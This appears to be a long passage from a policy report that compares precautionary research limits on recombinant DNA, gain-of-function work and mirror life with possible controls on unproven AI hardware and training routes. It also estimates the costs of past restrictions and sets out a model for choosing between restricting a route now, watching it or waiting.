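In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and a colleague worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment in 1971. By 1973 a simpler technique meant that many laboratories could do such work.

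In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, and the scientists who signed it did not know whether the danger was real. As far as anyone knows, laboratories everywhere complied.

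The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026). Companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for seven months before allowing it under a local ordinance.

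NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. In 1977 a meeting of infectious-disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found that viral DNA carried this way was far less infectious than the virus. Looser rules took effect in January 1979. NIH relaxed them further, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. The guidelines have nonetheless lasted almost 50 years. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the paperwork for low-risk research.

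The rules favoured one method over another in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. The strictest rules applied to genes taken from human cells, so in 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security military laboratory in England. Genentech, a young Californian company, built the gene chemically instead, which allowed it to use an ordinary laboratory, and it made the insulin first.

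### Two complaints about Asilomar

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. He and other critics thought that scientists had frightened the public about an imaginary hazard and burdened useful research for years. Later evidence largely supports their view of the hazard, but nobody had that evidence in 1974. The pause itself was short, and most of the burden came from the guidelines, which stayed strict for longer.

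Other critics thought the meeting was too narrow. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this turned a broad political question into a technical one about laboratory safety, which the scientists could settle themselves.

Asilomar's omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. The programme breached the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such work based on its purpose. Asilomar's precautions could reduce accidents in laboratories that cooperated, but they did nothing to stop a government from deliberately developing weapons.

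### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. The disputed kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

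In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. After these accidents, the White House stopped new funding on 17 October for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. NIH identified 21 projects to halt and later let ten of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS.

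The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review system. A committee would weigh the risks and benefits of any experiment likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund it. In its first four years the committee reviewed only three projects. Scientists may have proposed little such work, but critics suspected that NIH was referring too little of it to the committee.

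Both the pause and the review required someone to predict what an experiment would produce. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a bat coronavirus project that the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance ran with a laboratory in Wuhan. As a safeguard, NIH required the team to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, which meant relying on the researchers to report their own results. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported such a result immediately, which EcoHealth disputed. According to NIH, the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

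### From a list of viruses to all of biology

A broader review policy, published in 2024, never took full effect. Research institutions had prepared procedures for its start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

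NIH suspended 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, and some studied antibodies without using a pathogen. The 2014 pause named three viruses and halted about half as many projects.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bars federal money for research with any harmful biological agent if the research could seriously harm society and either seeks one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of achieving one. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Scientists must certify that their proposals contain no such work, and a new independent body reviews uncertain cases and may audit up to a quarter of the certificates.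 An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal grants and its eligibility for new life-science funding for up to five years.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told *Science* that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the prohibited categories are broad enough to weaken the response to future outbreaks.

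The policy's reach depends on federal money. Institutions that receive it must also report privately funded work of this kind, but stopping all such private work would take a new law. Earlier limits on federal funding for stem-cell research had a similar gap. The policy also permits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A funding ban can stop academic work within weeks, as the 2014 and 2025 suspensions showed. Nobody can say how many accidents either suspension prevented, because accidents are rare and the experiments might have been safe.

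### A warning about mirror life

Mirror life is the closest parallel to an unproven AI route because it does not exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Scientists might be able to develop one in the next 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). They cannot yet build even an ordinary bacterium from nonliving parts.

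Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might not control mirror bacteria either. Mirror bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Much of this is uncertain because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test.

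In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that no one should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence of safety. Some of them had spent years working towards mirror cells. One, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, writes in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the team had no expertise in ecology or medicine and did not see the danger until others presented evidence of it. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life.

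Researchers have given up little so far by not trying to make mirror cells. The American government funded two projects on mirror cells in 2019, for a total of nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Researchers who abandoned the goal could still study mirror molecules, which are useful in themselves and cannot reproduce.

Several meetings in 2025 were meant to turn the warning into a wider agreement. In February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar, fifty years after the first meeting there. The statement opposed creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would pose no severe risk. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

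The US National Academies held a workshop that September, at the request of a nonprofit that grew out of the original warning. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record more disagreement than the public statements suggest. Speakers disagreed about whether mirror cells would thrive in nature, and one thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. Another wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop while experts reviewed the evidence. The Academies endorsed none of these views.

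Official proposals became firmer in 2026. In *Mirror Life*, which BBC Science Focus dates to March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. In July, a six-word footnote in the American policy on high-risk research barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. *Science* reported that no government had yet banned the work by law and that some scientists considered a ban premature.

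### The organism or its precursors

Almost everyone in this debate opposes making a mirror bacterium. They disagree about *precursors*, intermediate results that a dangerous end product needs but that may also have harmless uses. The most important is a mirror ribosome. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins, so a mirror cell would need a mirror ribosome. A mirror ribosome could also make mirror proteins for drugs that last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response.

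The American policy prohibits the organism but lists no precursors. A reviewer might still apply it to a late step, because it covers work with a "substantial risk" of a prohibited outcome, but researchers cannot tell in advance at which step the risk becomes substantial. The original warning did not define that point either.

Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, say that such vagueness could lead researchers to think everything is permitted short of the last, almost trivial step. Or funders might refuse anything that could someday help researchers reach that step, which would include most of biochemistry. They therefore propose choosing a clear barrier, stopping there, and deciding whether to move it only after reviewing the risks and benefits. They suggest five candidate barriers, listed here from earliest to latest.

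| Where research would stop | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone builds an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Leaves the widest margin | Gives up valuable research unrelated to mirror life |
| Before a mirror ribosome | Everyone would know if a scientist crossed it | Gives up an efficient way of making mirror drugs |
| Before anyone encloses mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | No cell can exist without an enclosure | Very close to a mirror cell, with investors perhaps already committed |
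| Before a mirror cell can reproduce | Easy for the public to understand | Scientists would have little reason to go this far and then stop |
| Before a mirror cell can reproduce outside the laboratory | Allows the most research | Depends on safeguards that someone could remove |

Evans and colleagues judge a barrier by whether people can tell which side of it an experiment falls on and whether it marks a morally important difference. Their model is the rule in human gene editing that scientists may alter a patient's body cells but may not make changes that children would inherit. They say this rule has held for 50 years, but it failed at least once, in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him at once and a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the clear line probably made this response quicker.

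In reply to Evans and colleagues, a RAND scientist argued for a firmer line because decision points work for researchers who follow the rules, but not for someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Such a person would need legitimate laboratories to do the long, expensive foundational research first. The scientist therefore wants a "firebreak", a gap wide enough that no malicious group could cross it unaided, even if that means losing some useful medicine. In a slide presentation to the National Academies, a speaker also opposed research intended to establish "key enabling technologies" for mirror life.

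The argument for a firebreak is strong if a published method makes the remaining steps easy. Two of the original authors expect that removing the built-in safeguards from a mirror bacterium would take only moderate training, which is strong evidence against relying on the last barrier in the table. It is much less certain how hard it would be to get from a mirror ribosome to a living cell. Participants in the National Academies' workshop thought that major technical obstacles might remain, though one suggested the ribosome as a possible red line because it could open a path to self-replication.

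Banning mirror ribosomes may also sacrifice less than it first appears. Chemists can already make many mirror proteins without them, so the main loss would be in efficiency and scale.

The two camps differ less in practice than in their arguments. Evans and colleagues suggest that the mirror ribosome could be "the prohibited step for now", which would leave a considerable gap before a mirror cell. They would let society move the barrier later if the evidence changed. A supporter of the firebreak would object that each move gives malicious groups more to work with and that nobody can take back a published method. Barnett makes the same argument about AI algorithms.

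### Who would police the boundary

In the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, three researchers make a similar proposal for staged limits. They recommend "evidence gates", scientific milestones chosen in advance that trigger a reassessment, though someone must still notice when a laboratory reaches one. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* suggests working through funders, publishers, oversight committees and suppliers of specialised materials, who could, for example, screen customers who order custom reagents and synthetic enzymes.

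Existing biosafety categories may not help much with artificial cells, which range from mixtures of chemicals that cannot reproduce to systems with complete genomes (Tucholski, 2026, *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*). Rules that apply to a named organism or a listed DNA sequence can miss systems along that range. Tucholski would look at what a system can do and how people intend to use it.

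Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, see mirror life as a rare chance to act before a threat exists. They contrast it with nuclear diplomacy, which began in 1946, after the United States had used the bomb. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* concludes that secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are available worldwide. It recommends openness and early talks with China, since an agreement among American allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. This is almost the opposite of the approach taken by the four governments that tried to hide the centrifuge while continuing to develop it.

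### The conditions, applied to AI

These limits seem to have held partly because few laboratories were involved, the laboratories shared funders, the limits were easy to state, and little profit was at stake. Three cases are too few to prove that these conditions were the causes. Leading scientists in the field had also asked for two of the limits, which made compliance easier.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
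|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | A small but growing field | 21 projects identified | No known team still has the goal |
| Shared funders | NIH and its counterparts abroad | US federal agencies | Mostly public funders |
| A line people can name | Two listed kinds of experiment | Three named viruses, but disputed predictions of results | Clear for the organism, open for precursors |
| Little profit at stake | No products yet | Few direct commercial uses | None expected from the organism, some from mirror molecules |

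Hardware routes partly meet the first condition. Making a competitive photonic processor takes specialised engineers and access to a chip factory, so a regulator could identify many of the serious teams, though they work in several countries. With new training methods, by contrast, a few people with rented chips can test a learning rule, and the Agora run had hundreds of contributors, so a letter in a scientific journal would not reach everyone who could continue the work.

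Funding gives governments some influence over early research on photonic, neuromorphic and superconducting chips, much of which takes place in universities. An agency could attach conditions to its grants, as the NIH did, but only in its own country, and China is funding photonic computing as a priority. Companies pay for much of the work on training methods. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo and Meta's researchers did the early work on latent reasoning, and neither company has a research grant that an agency could withdraw.

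For some AI routes, a rule can set a limit that a team would know it had crossed. A ban on training models above a stated size on photonic processors would do this, much like the mirror-ribosome barrier. A ban on research "likely to reduce the compute needed for training tenfold" would have the same weakness as the gain-of-function rules. Honest applicants would disagree about whether it applied to them, because small tests are a poor guide to large models.

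The biggest difference between AI and the biological cases is profit. The recombinant DNA pause came two years before Genentech was founded, and no company lost sales by observing it. Lightelligence, by contrast, already has public shareholders. Like mirror proteins, its optical links are useful products whose development also supports the technology that worries regulators. A government would also have a strategic reason to resist limits. A cheaper way of building AI would give its owner an advantage, at least at first, whereas a mirror bacterium could harm the country that made it as badly as any other.

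Superconducting computing probably comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It needs unusual equipment, few groups work on it, public agencies pay for much of the research, and it earns little money. Governments might therefore find it easier to agree on limits for it than for decentralised training. But its processors are still very simple, and there is little evidence so far that it will ever undermine a rule based on ordinary chips.

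## Estimating the collateral costs

Limits on superconducting computing would cost little today, but photonic computing shares its engineers, factories and components with telecommunications and data centres. Before restricting a route, a government should estimate the harm to everything else, which can take several forms:

- Research stops, and so do the later discoveries that would have built on it.
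- Companies lose foreign sales, including some that the rule still allows.
- Researchers and firms move abroad. The body that oversees RISC-V, a free standard for chip design, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade rules.
- Foreign rivals grow stronger as buyers look for suppliers they can rely on.
- The public loses harmless or even safer uses of the technology.
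- Officials gain powers to monitor research, which they or their successors may abuse.

Economists have measured lost research and lost sales after several past restrictions. None of those restrictions applied to an unproven AI route, so the results are a better guide to who loses than to how much they lose.

### Stem-cell research after 2001

Scientists in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines that already existed. Like the pause on gain-of-function research, the policy covered only federal money, so scientists could still study newer lines with private or state funds.

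Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, chose 16 important early papers on these cells and counted the later papers that cited them each year, separating American teams from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that attracted similar excitement at the time and that the policy did not affect. Let *S* be the ratio of American to foreign citations for stem cells and *G* the same ratio for RNA interference, with 1 and 2 marking the periods before and after the policy. The effect is then roughly

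(*S*₂ / *S*₁) / (*G*₂ / *G*₁) − 1.

Dividing by *G*₂ / *G*₁ removes changes that affected American biology in general, such as the growth of research in Asia. If *S* fell from 1 to 0.37 while *G* fell from 1 to 0.9, the effect would be 0.37 / 0.9 − 1, a fall of 59%. Those inputs are invented, but Furman and colleagues found the same 59% fall for 2002 and 2003, after also adjusting for the age of each paper. The gap averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

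Research output recovered almost to the expected level at the top 25 American universities, but only in part at other institutions. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept the work physically separate from anything with federal funding. Other American researchers worked with foreign partners, and output from those collaborations fell only in 2001.

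Some of the damage came before the policy. American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, when scientists were waiting to see what the new president would do. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher in San Francisco, announced a move to Cambridge, England, that July. A government that spends a long time openly considering a restriction may cause some of the damage before it decides anything.

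The method compares American research with foreign research, so it cannot show whether the world lost discoveries or other countries made them instead. It also misses work that took a new direction, such as the Japanese discovery in 2006 of how to turn ordinary cells into ones very like embryonic stem cells.

A limit on federal funding for photonic or neuromorphic computing would probably have similar effects. University groups without rich donors would stop, while Google and other large companies could continue with their own money.

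### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national defence. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, covering about one application in 25. Inventors could offer their work to the government but had no right of appeal. Officials cancelled nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so an order could last anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when it was issued.

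Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these differences to estimate the effects of secrecy. He first compared companies by the share of their wartime applications in each field that officials had made secret. After the war, a company with all its applications secret was about 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a company with almost none, relative to their records in the early 1930s. The gap lasted until at least 1960. It was largest, at 40 to 67 points, for companies with fewer than 20 earlier patents. Companies with government research contracts showed no clear effect, probably because they still had a customer.

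Gross then looked at whether other inventors built on the secret work. Among companies without government contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions rather than permanently preventing them. Secrecy also hurt sales. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from DuPont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues but appeared at the normal rate by 1949.

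Secrecy also kept the patented ideas from spreading. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than other new terms were until 1945, when their use jumped.

Companies that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and hidden the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains most of the decline, because larger companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. The total effect on American invention is unknown because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, and no clean comparison group exists.

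The burden on small firms could also arise with AI routes, because many of the companies working on them are start-ups with a single technology. Google could move its engineers from photonic computing to other work if that route were restricted, but a restriction on thermodynamic chips would leave Extropic with nothing to sell, because it makes only those chips.

### The American share of the satellite market

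In 1999 American makers of commercial satellites again had to follow ITAR, the export rules for weapons. Congress had tightened the rules after the government accused two manufacturers of helping China investigate failed rocket launches. The American industry's share of the world market then fell, and people still disagree about how much the rules contributed.

The main official study is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The American share of world revenue from making satellites averaged 63% in 1996–98 and 42% in 2002–06. The fall was much smaller, from 72% to 62%, in a count of the large communications satellites launched into high, fixed orbits. The study also used a government survey of 274 space businesses. The 202 that replied reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, mainly because licences took so long. The government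 had refused fewer than 1% of applications. Complying with the export rules cost the industry another $49 million a year.

Other estimates are further apart. A study by an industry association and a consultancy found a drop of 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York, cites another trade association's figures of 75% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. That association's members also said the rules cost them $20.8 billion a year, about 35 times the annual loss in the government survey. Worldwide revenue from making satellites never exceeded $12.4 billion a year from 1996 to 2006, so the estimate either covers much more than satellites or is wrong.

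Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that even the official study exaggerates the effect of the rules. Satellite makers record revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the sale, so many satellites in the 1996–98 figures were sold under the earlier strict rules. The decline also coincided with the dot-com collapse and the 2001 recession, and two American satellite operators, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt between 1999 and 2002. Most importantly, the American share was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, a year before the government relaxed the rules. This recovery contradicts the trade expert William Reinsch, who called the lost share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

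One weakness in Hoffner's criticism is that the revenue figures include government satellites, so a few expensive military launches can raise the American share even if no foreign customers return. The industry might also have done even better under looser rules. Via Satellite (2000) conceded that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline the controls caused.

There is more direct evidence that the rules helped foreign rivals. Alcatel, a French company, began marketing satellites without American parts in 2002, and the European Space Agency paid to develop replacement components. In a later government survey, 223 companies said the rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer such products, although only 23 said they had moved production or research abroad. These are the opinions of companies that wanted looser rules. By 2013 Alcatel's successor had stopped selling these satellites,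 and American investigators found that its best-selling model had contained American parts all along. The rules probably did reduce American sales and give rivals an opening, but we can't tell from the market-share figures how large or lasting the loss was.

### What recent controls cost American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied the American suppliers of Chinese companies that the US government put on its export blacklists. Their estimates cover all industries, not only chips, and their share-price data run from 2010 to 2022. They compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers.

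When a customer joined a list, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The loss averaged $857 million for each of the 156 suppliers in the sample, or $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, but investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

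The $130 billion measures investors' first reaction. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (2025), Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli report that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. Hurried selling may have exaggerated the original loss, or investors may now demand a higher return for a risk that remains.

Suppliers also went further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods. An early control would put fewer sales at risk, since an unproven route has few customers. But if a rule on photonic processors made laser manufacturers equally cautious, they might stop selling ordinary telecommunications parts too.

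### Whether controls speed up the alternatives

Critics often say that American chip controls push China towards development routes that could make the controls useless. Chinese work on alternatives has certainly grown since the United States restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. Beijing called for new paths to general AI in May 2023. SpikingBrain and Peking University's analogue chip came in 2025, and the Shanghai photonics laboratory in 2026.

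However, much of this work began earlier. Zhejiang University presented a neuromorphic chip called Darwin in 2015, and Tsinghua University published another, Tianjic, in 2019. Lightelligence was founded in 2017. Hannas and Chang had already described China's state-backed programme on brain-inspired AI in 2021.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and interest in every kind of AI hardware rose around the world. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher could use the same method as Furman and colleagues. Suppose that Chinese papers on photonic computing tripled while foreign ones doubled, and that in optical sensing, which needs no AI chips, Chinese papers grew by 40% and foreign ones not at all. The controls would then account for an increase of (3/2) / (1.4/1) − 1, or about 7%, even though Chinese output in photonic computing had tripled. The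 real effect could be much larger or smaller, and a list of new laboratories is not enough to estimate it.

Evidence from companies offers some support for the critics. Clayton, Coppola, Maggiori and Schreger used AI to analyse more than 800,000 corporate documents, according to Columbia Business School. In another account of how companies respond to economic pressure, the school says that the targets of export controls "turn to innovation". Corporate documents are doubtful evidence of causes, though, because a company that has lost its suppliers has an incentive to tell investors that it is solving the problem through innovation.

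A company cut off from a product usually looks first for another source of it. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese firms took on new Chinese suppliers, while their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. A buyer who cannot get an H100 is more likely to choose a Chinese GPU than a slower, less efficient photonic processor. Even SpikingBrain's developers trained their models on Chinese-made GPUs.

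The controls have therefore probably given Chinese laboratories an extra argument for funding, but there is little evidence that they have brought any alternative route much closer. An early control on the alternative itself, by contrast, would make some inputs harder to get but could also draw attention to it, as the leak of the centrifuge talks did for centrifuges in 1960.

### Lost benefits and new powers

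The most obvious benefit that a restriction could give up is lower energy use. Suppose photonic computing has a 5% chance of maturing, and that it would then handle a fifth of AI computing and halve the energy used for that share. That would save 10% of AI's electricity, so the expected saving today is 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, but an official must use the same probability to estimate both the savings lost and the danger prevented, because if photonic computing never works, restricting it affects neither.

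Some unproven chips might also make AI safer. A neuromorphic chip could use so little power that a hearing aid or heart monitor could analyse recordings itself instead of sending them to a company's servers. Analogue chips might make models harder to steal. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton described "mortal" computation, in which a model learns to use the quirks of one chip, so its weights are useless on any other. A thief could not simply copy such a model, which would ease Barnett's worry that nobody can recall a model once it has spread, but the thief might still train another model on its answers.

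Controls on research also require someone to monitor researchers. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, then withdrew it after protests. Officials with access to laboratories' plans could leak trade secrets, favour established companies or harass critics. These risks are hard to estimate, but a well-designed law can reduce them. Gross notes that the wartime secrecy orders had no expiry date or right of appeal, and that the peacetime law of 1951 introduced both.

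### A checklist for a cost estimate

Suppose the United States were considering a ban on exporting photonic AI processors and the software used to design them. An estimate of the costs should answer four questions.

1. *Who is affected?* The estimate should cover telecommunications companies, universities and start-ups that use the same inputs, as well as the makers of the processors. It should list small firms separately and allow for suppliers who avoid lawful sales to be safe.
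2. *For how long?* The costs may begin when officials first discuss the ban in public, and they may continue after it ends. The estimate should give both dates and say who can extend the ban.
3. *Can the loss be reversed?* A delayed experiment can go ahead later, and customers may return. A start-up that has closed or a team that has moved abroad is much harder to get back, so the estimate should count these separately.
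4. *Which number would show that the estimate was wrong?* Officials should choose it before the ban begins, along with a comparison group and a date. They might predict that the American share of photonic-computing papers will fall by no more than 10% in two years, relative to the American share in optical sensing. A fall of 30% would mean that they had badly underestimated the cost to research.

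## Deciding whether to restrict, watch or wait

An official deciding whether to impose a control has to judge what it would cost, how likely the route is to work, how much harm the route would do, and how much of that harm a control could still prevent if the government waited.

A simple rule combines these judgements. Suppose a government can restrict a route now, or wait and restrict it only if it works. Let

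- *p* be the chance that the route matures,
- *H* the harm it would do if it matured and nobody controlled it,
- *e*₀ and *e*₁ the shares of that harm that early and late control would prevent,
- *C*₀ the cost of early control, which society pays whether or not the route ever works, and
- *C*₁ the cost of late control, which society pays only if the route matures.

The expected total of costs and remaining harm is *C*₀ + *pH*(1 − *e*₀) under early control and *p*[*C*₁ + *H*(1 − *e*₁)] under waiting. Early control is therefore better when

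*pH*(*e*₀ − *e*₁) > *C*₀ − *pC*₁.

The left side is the extra harm that acting early prevents, and the right side is the extra cost. The two are equal at the break-even probability, *p* = *C*₀ / [*H*(*e*₀ − *e*₁) + *C*₁].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* = 1,000, *C*₀ = 15 and *C*₁ = 20, which could be in billions of dollars, and that *e*₀ = 0.6 and *e*₁ = 0.4. The break-even probability is 15 / (200 + 20), or about 6.8%. If the route has a 5% chance of maturing, the expected total is 15 + 20 = 35 with early control and 0.05 × 620 = 31 with waiting, so the government should wait. At 10%, the totals are 55 and 62, so it should act early.

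The example treats *C*₀ as fixed, although the lost benefits it includes are larger for a route that is more likely to work.

### The gap between early and late control

Public debate on early controls is mostly about *p* and *H*, but the gap *e*₀ − *e*₁ matters just as much. The table uses the same costs and shows how the break-even probability changes.

| Harm *H* | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
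|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 38% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The gap between *e*₀ and *e*₁ may be small for many AI routes, for opposite reasons. A working photonic processor would still need a chip factory and years of production, so a late control could restrict much of the supply, which makes *e*₁ fairly high. A new learning rule would be almost impossible to withdraw after publication, so *e*₁ is low. But *e*₀ is low too, because a few people with rented chips can develop one unnoticed.

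Early control is most valuable when a government has leverage now that it will lose later. This was true of the centrifuge in 1960, when few countries had the precision engineering to build one. If an early control draws attention to the route, as the leak of the centrifuge talks did, the gap could be negative, and a larger *H* would then make early control look worse.

### Watching

A government can also monitor a route without restricting it. Suppose monitoring costs 2 and raises *e*₁ from 0.4 to 0.5, because officials get earlier notice and have a control drafted in advance. The expected total is then 2 + *p*(20 + 500).

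| Chance of maturing | Restrict now | Wait | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0 | **6.2** | 7.2 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 31.0 | **28.0** |
| 10% | 55.0 | 62.0 | **54.0** |
| 15% | **75.0** | 93.0 | 80.0 |

With these numbers, waiting is best below 2%, watching is best from 2% to about 10.8%, and restricting is best above that. A 10% chance seemed to justify restricting a route early when the only alternative was to wait, but it doesn't when watching is also an option. Anyone who proposes a restriction should compare it with watching as well as with waiting.

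Nuclear inspectors already run a scheme of this kind that takes little effort, collecting voluntary reports on separated neptunium. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar approach from economics, in which a regulator first decides whether an AI system needs a limited trial, then uses the results to release or withdraw it. In the paper's model, this achieves the best outcome for society and a tax on harm does not, partly because the regulator cannot see how risky the developers think the system is.

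Monitoring helps only if it raises *e*₁. Officials gain nothing from the 2 they spend on monitoring if they cannot act on the reports they receive or if the route they are watching leaves nothing to observe.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the classic analysis of such choices, is about whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it would be worth if preserved. Developers who leave a forest standing can still clear it later, but they can't reverse the decision once they have cleared it.

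Suppose, with invented numbers again, that farming the land in the future is worth 120, and that the preserved forest will turn out to be worth either 300 or 40, with equal probability. Someone who must choose now would compare 120 with the forest's average of 170 and preserve it for good. Someone who can wait will keep the forest if it is worth 300 and clear it if it is worth 40, for an average of (300 + 120)/2 = 210. Economists call the gain of 40 over 170 the quasi-option value, or simply the option value. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, clearing the forest today is worthwhile if farming brings in more than 50 extra in the meantime. Including the option value raises that threshold to 90.

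Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that delay gains nothing unless the decision-maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it. The extra value of waiting may also be modest. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world.

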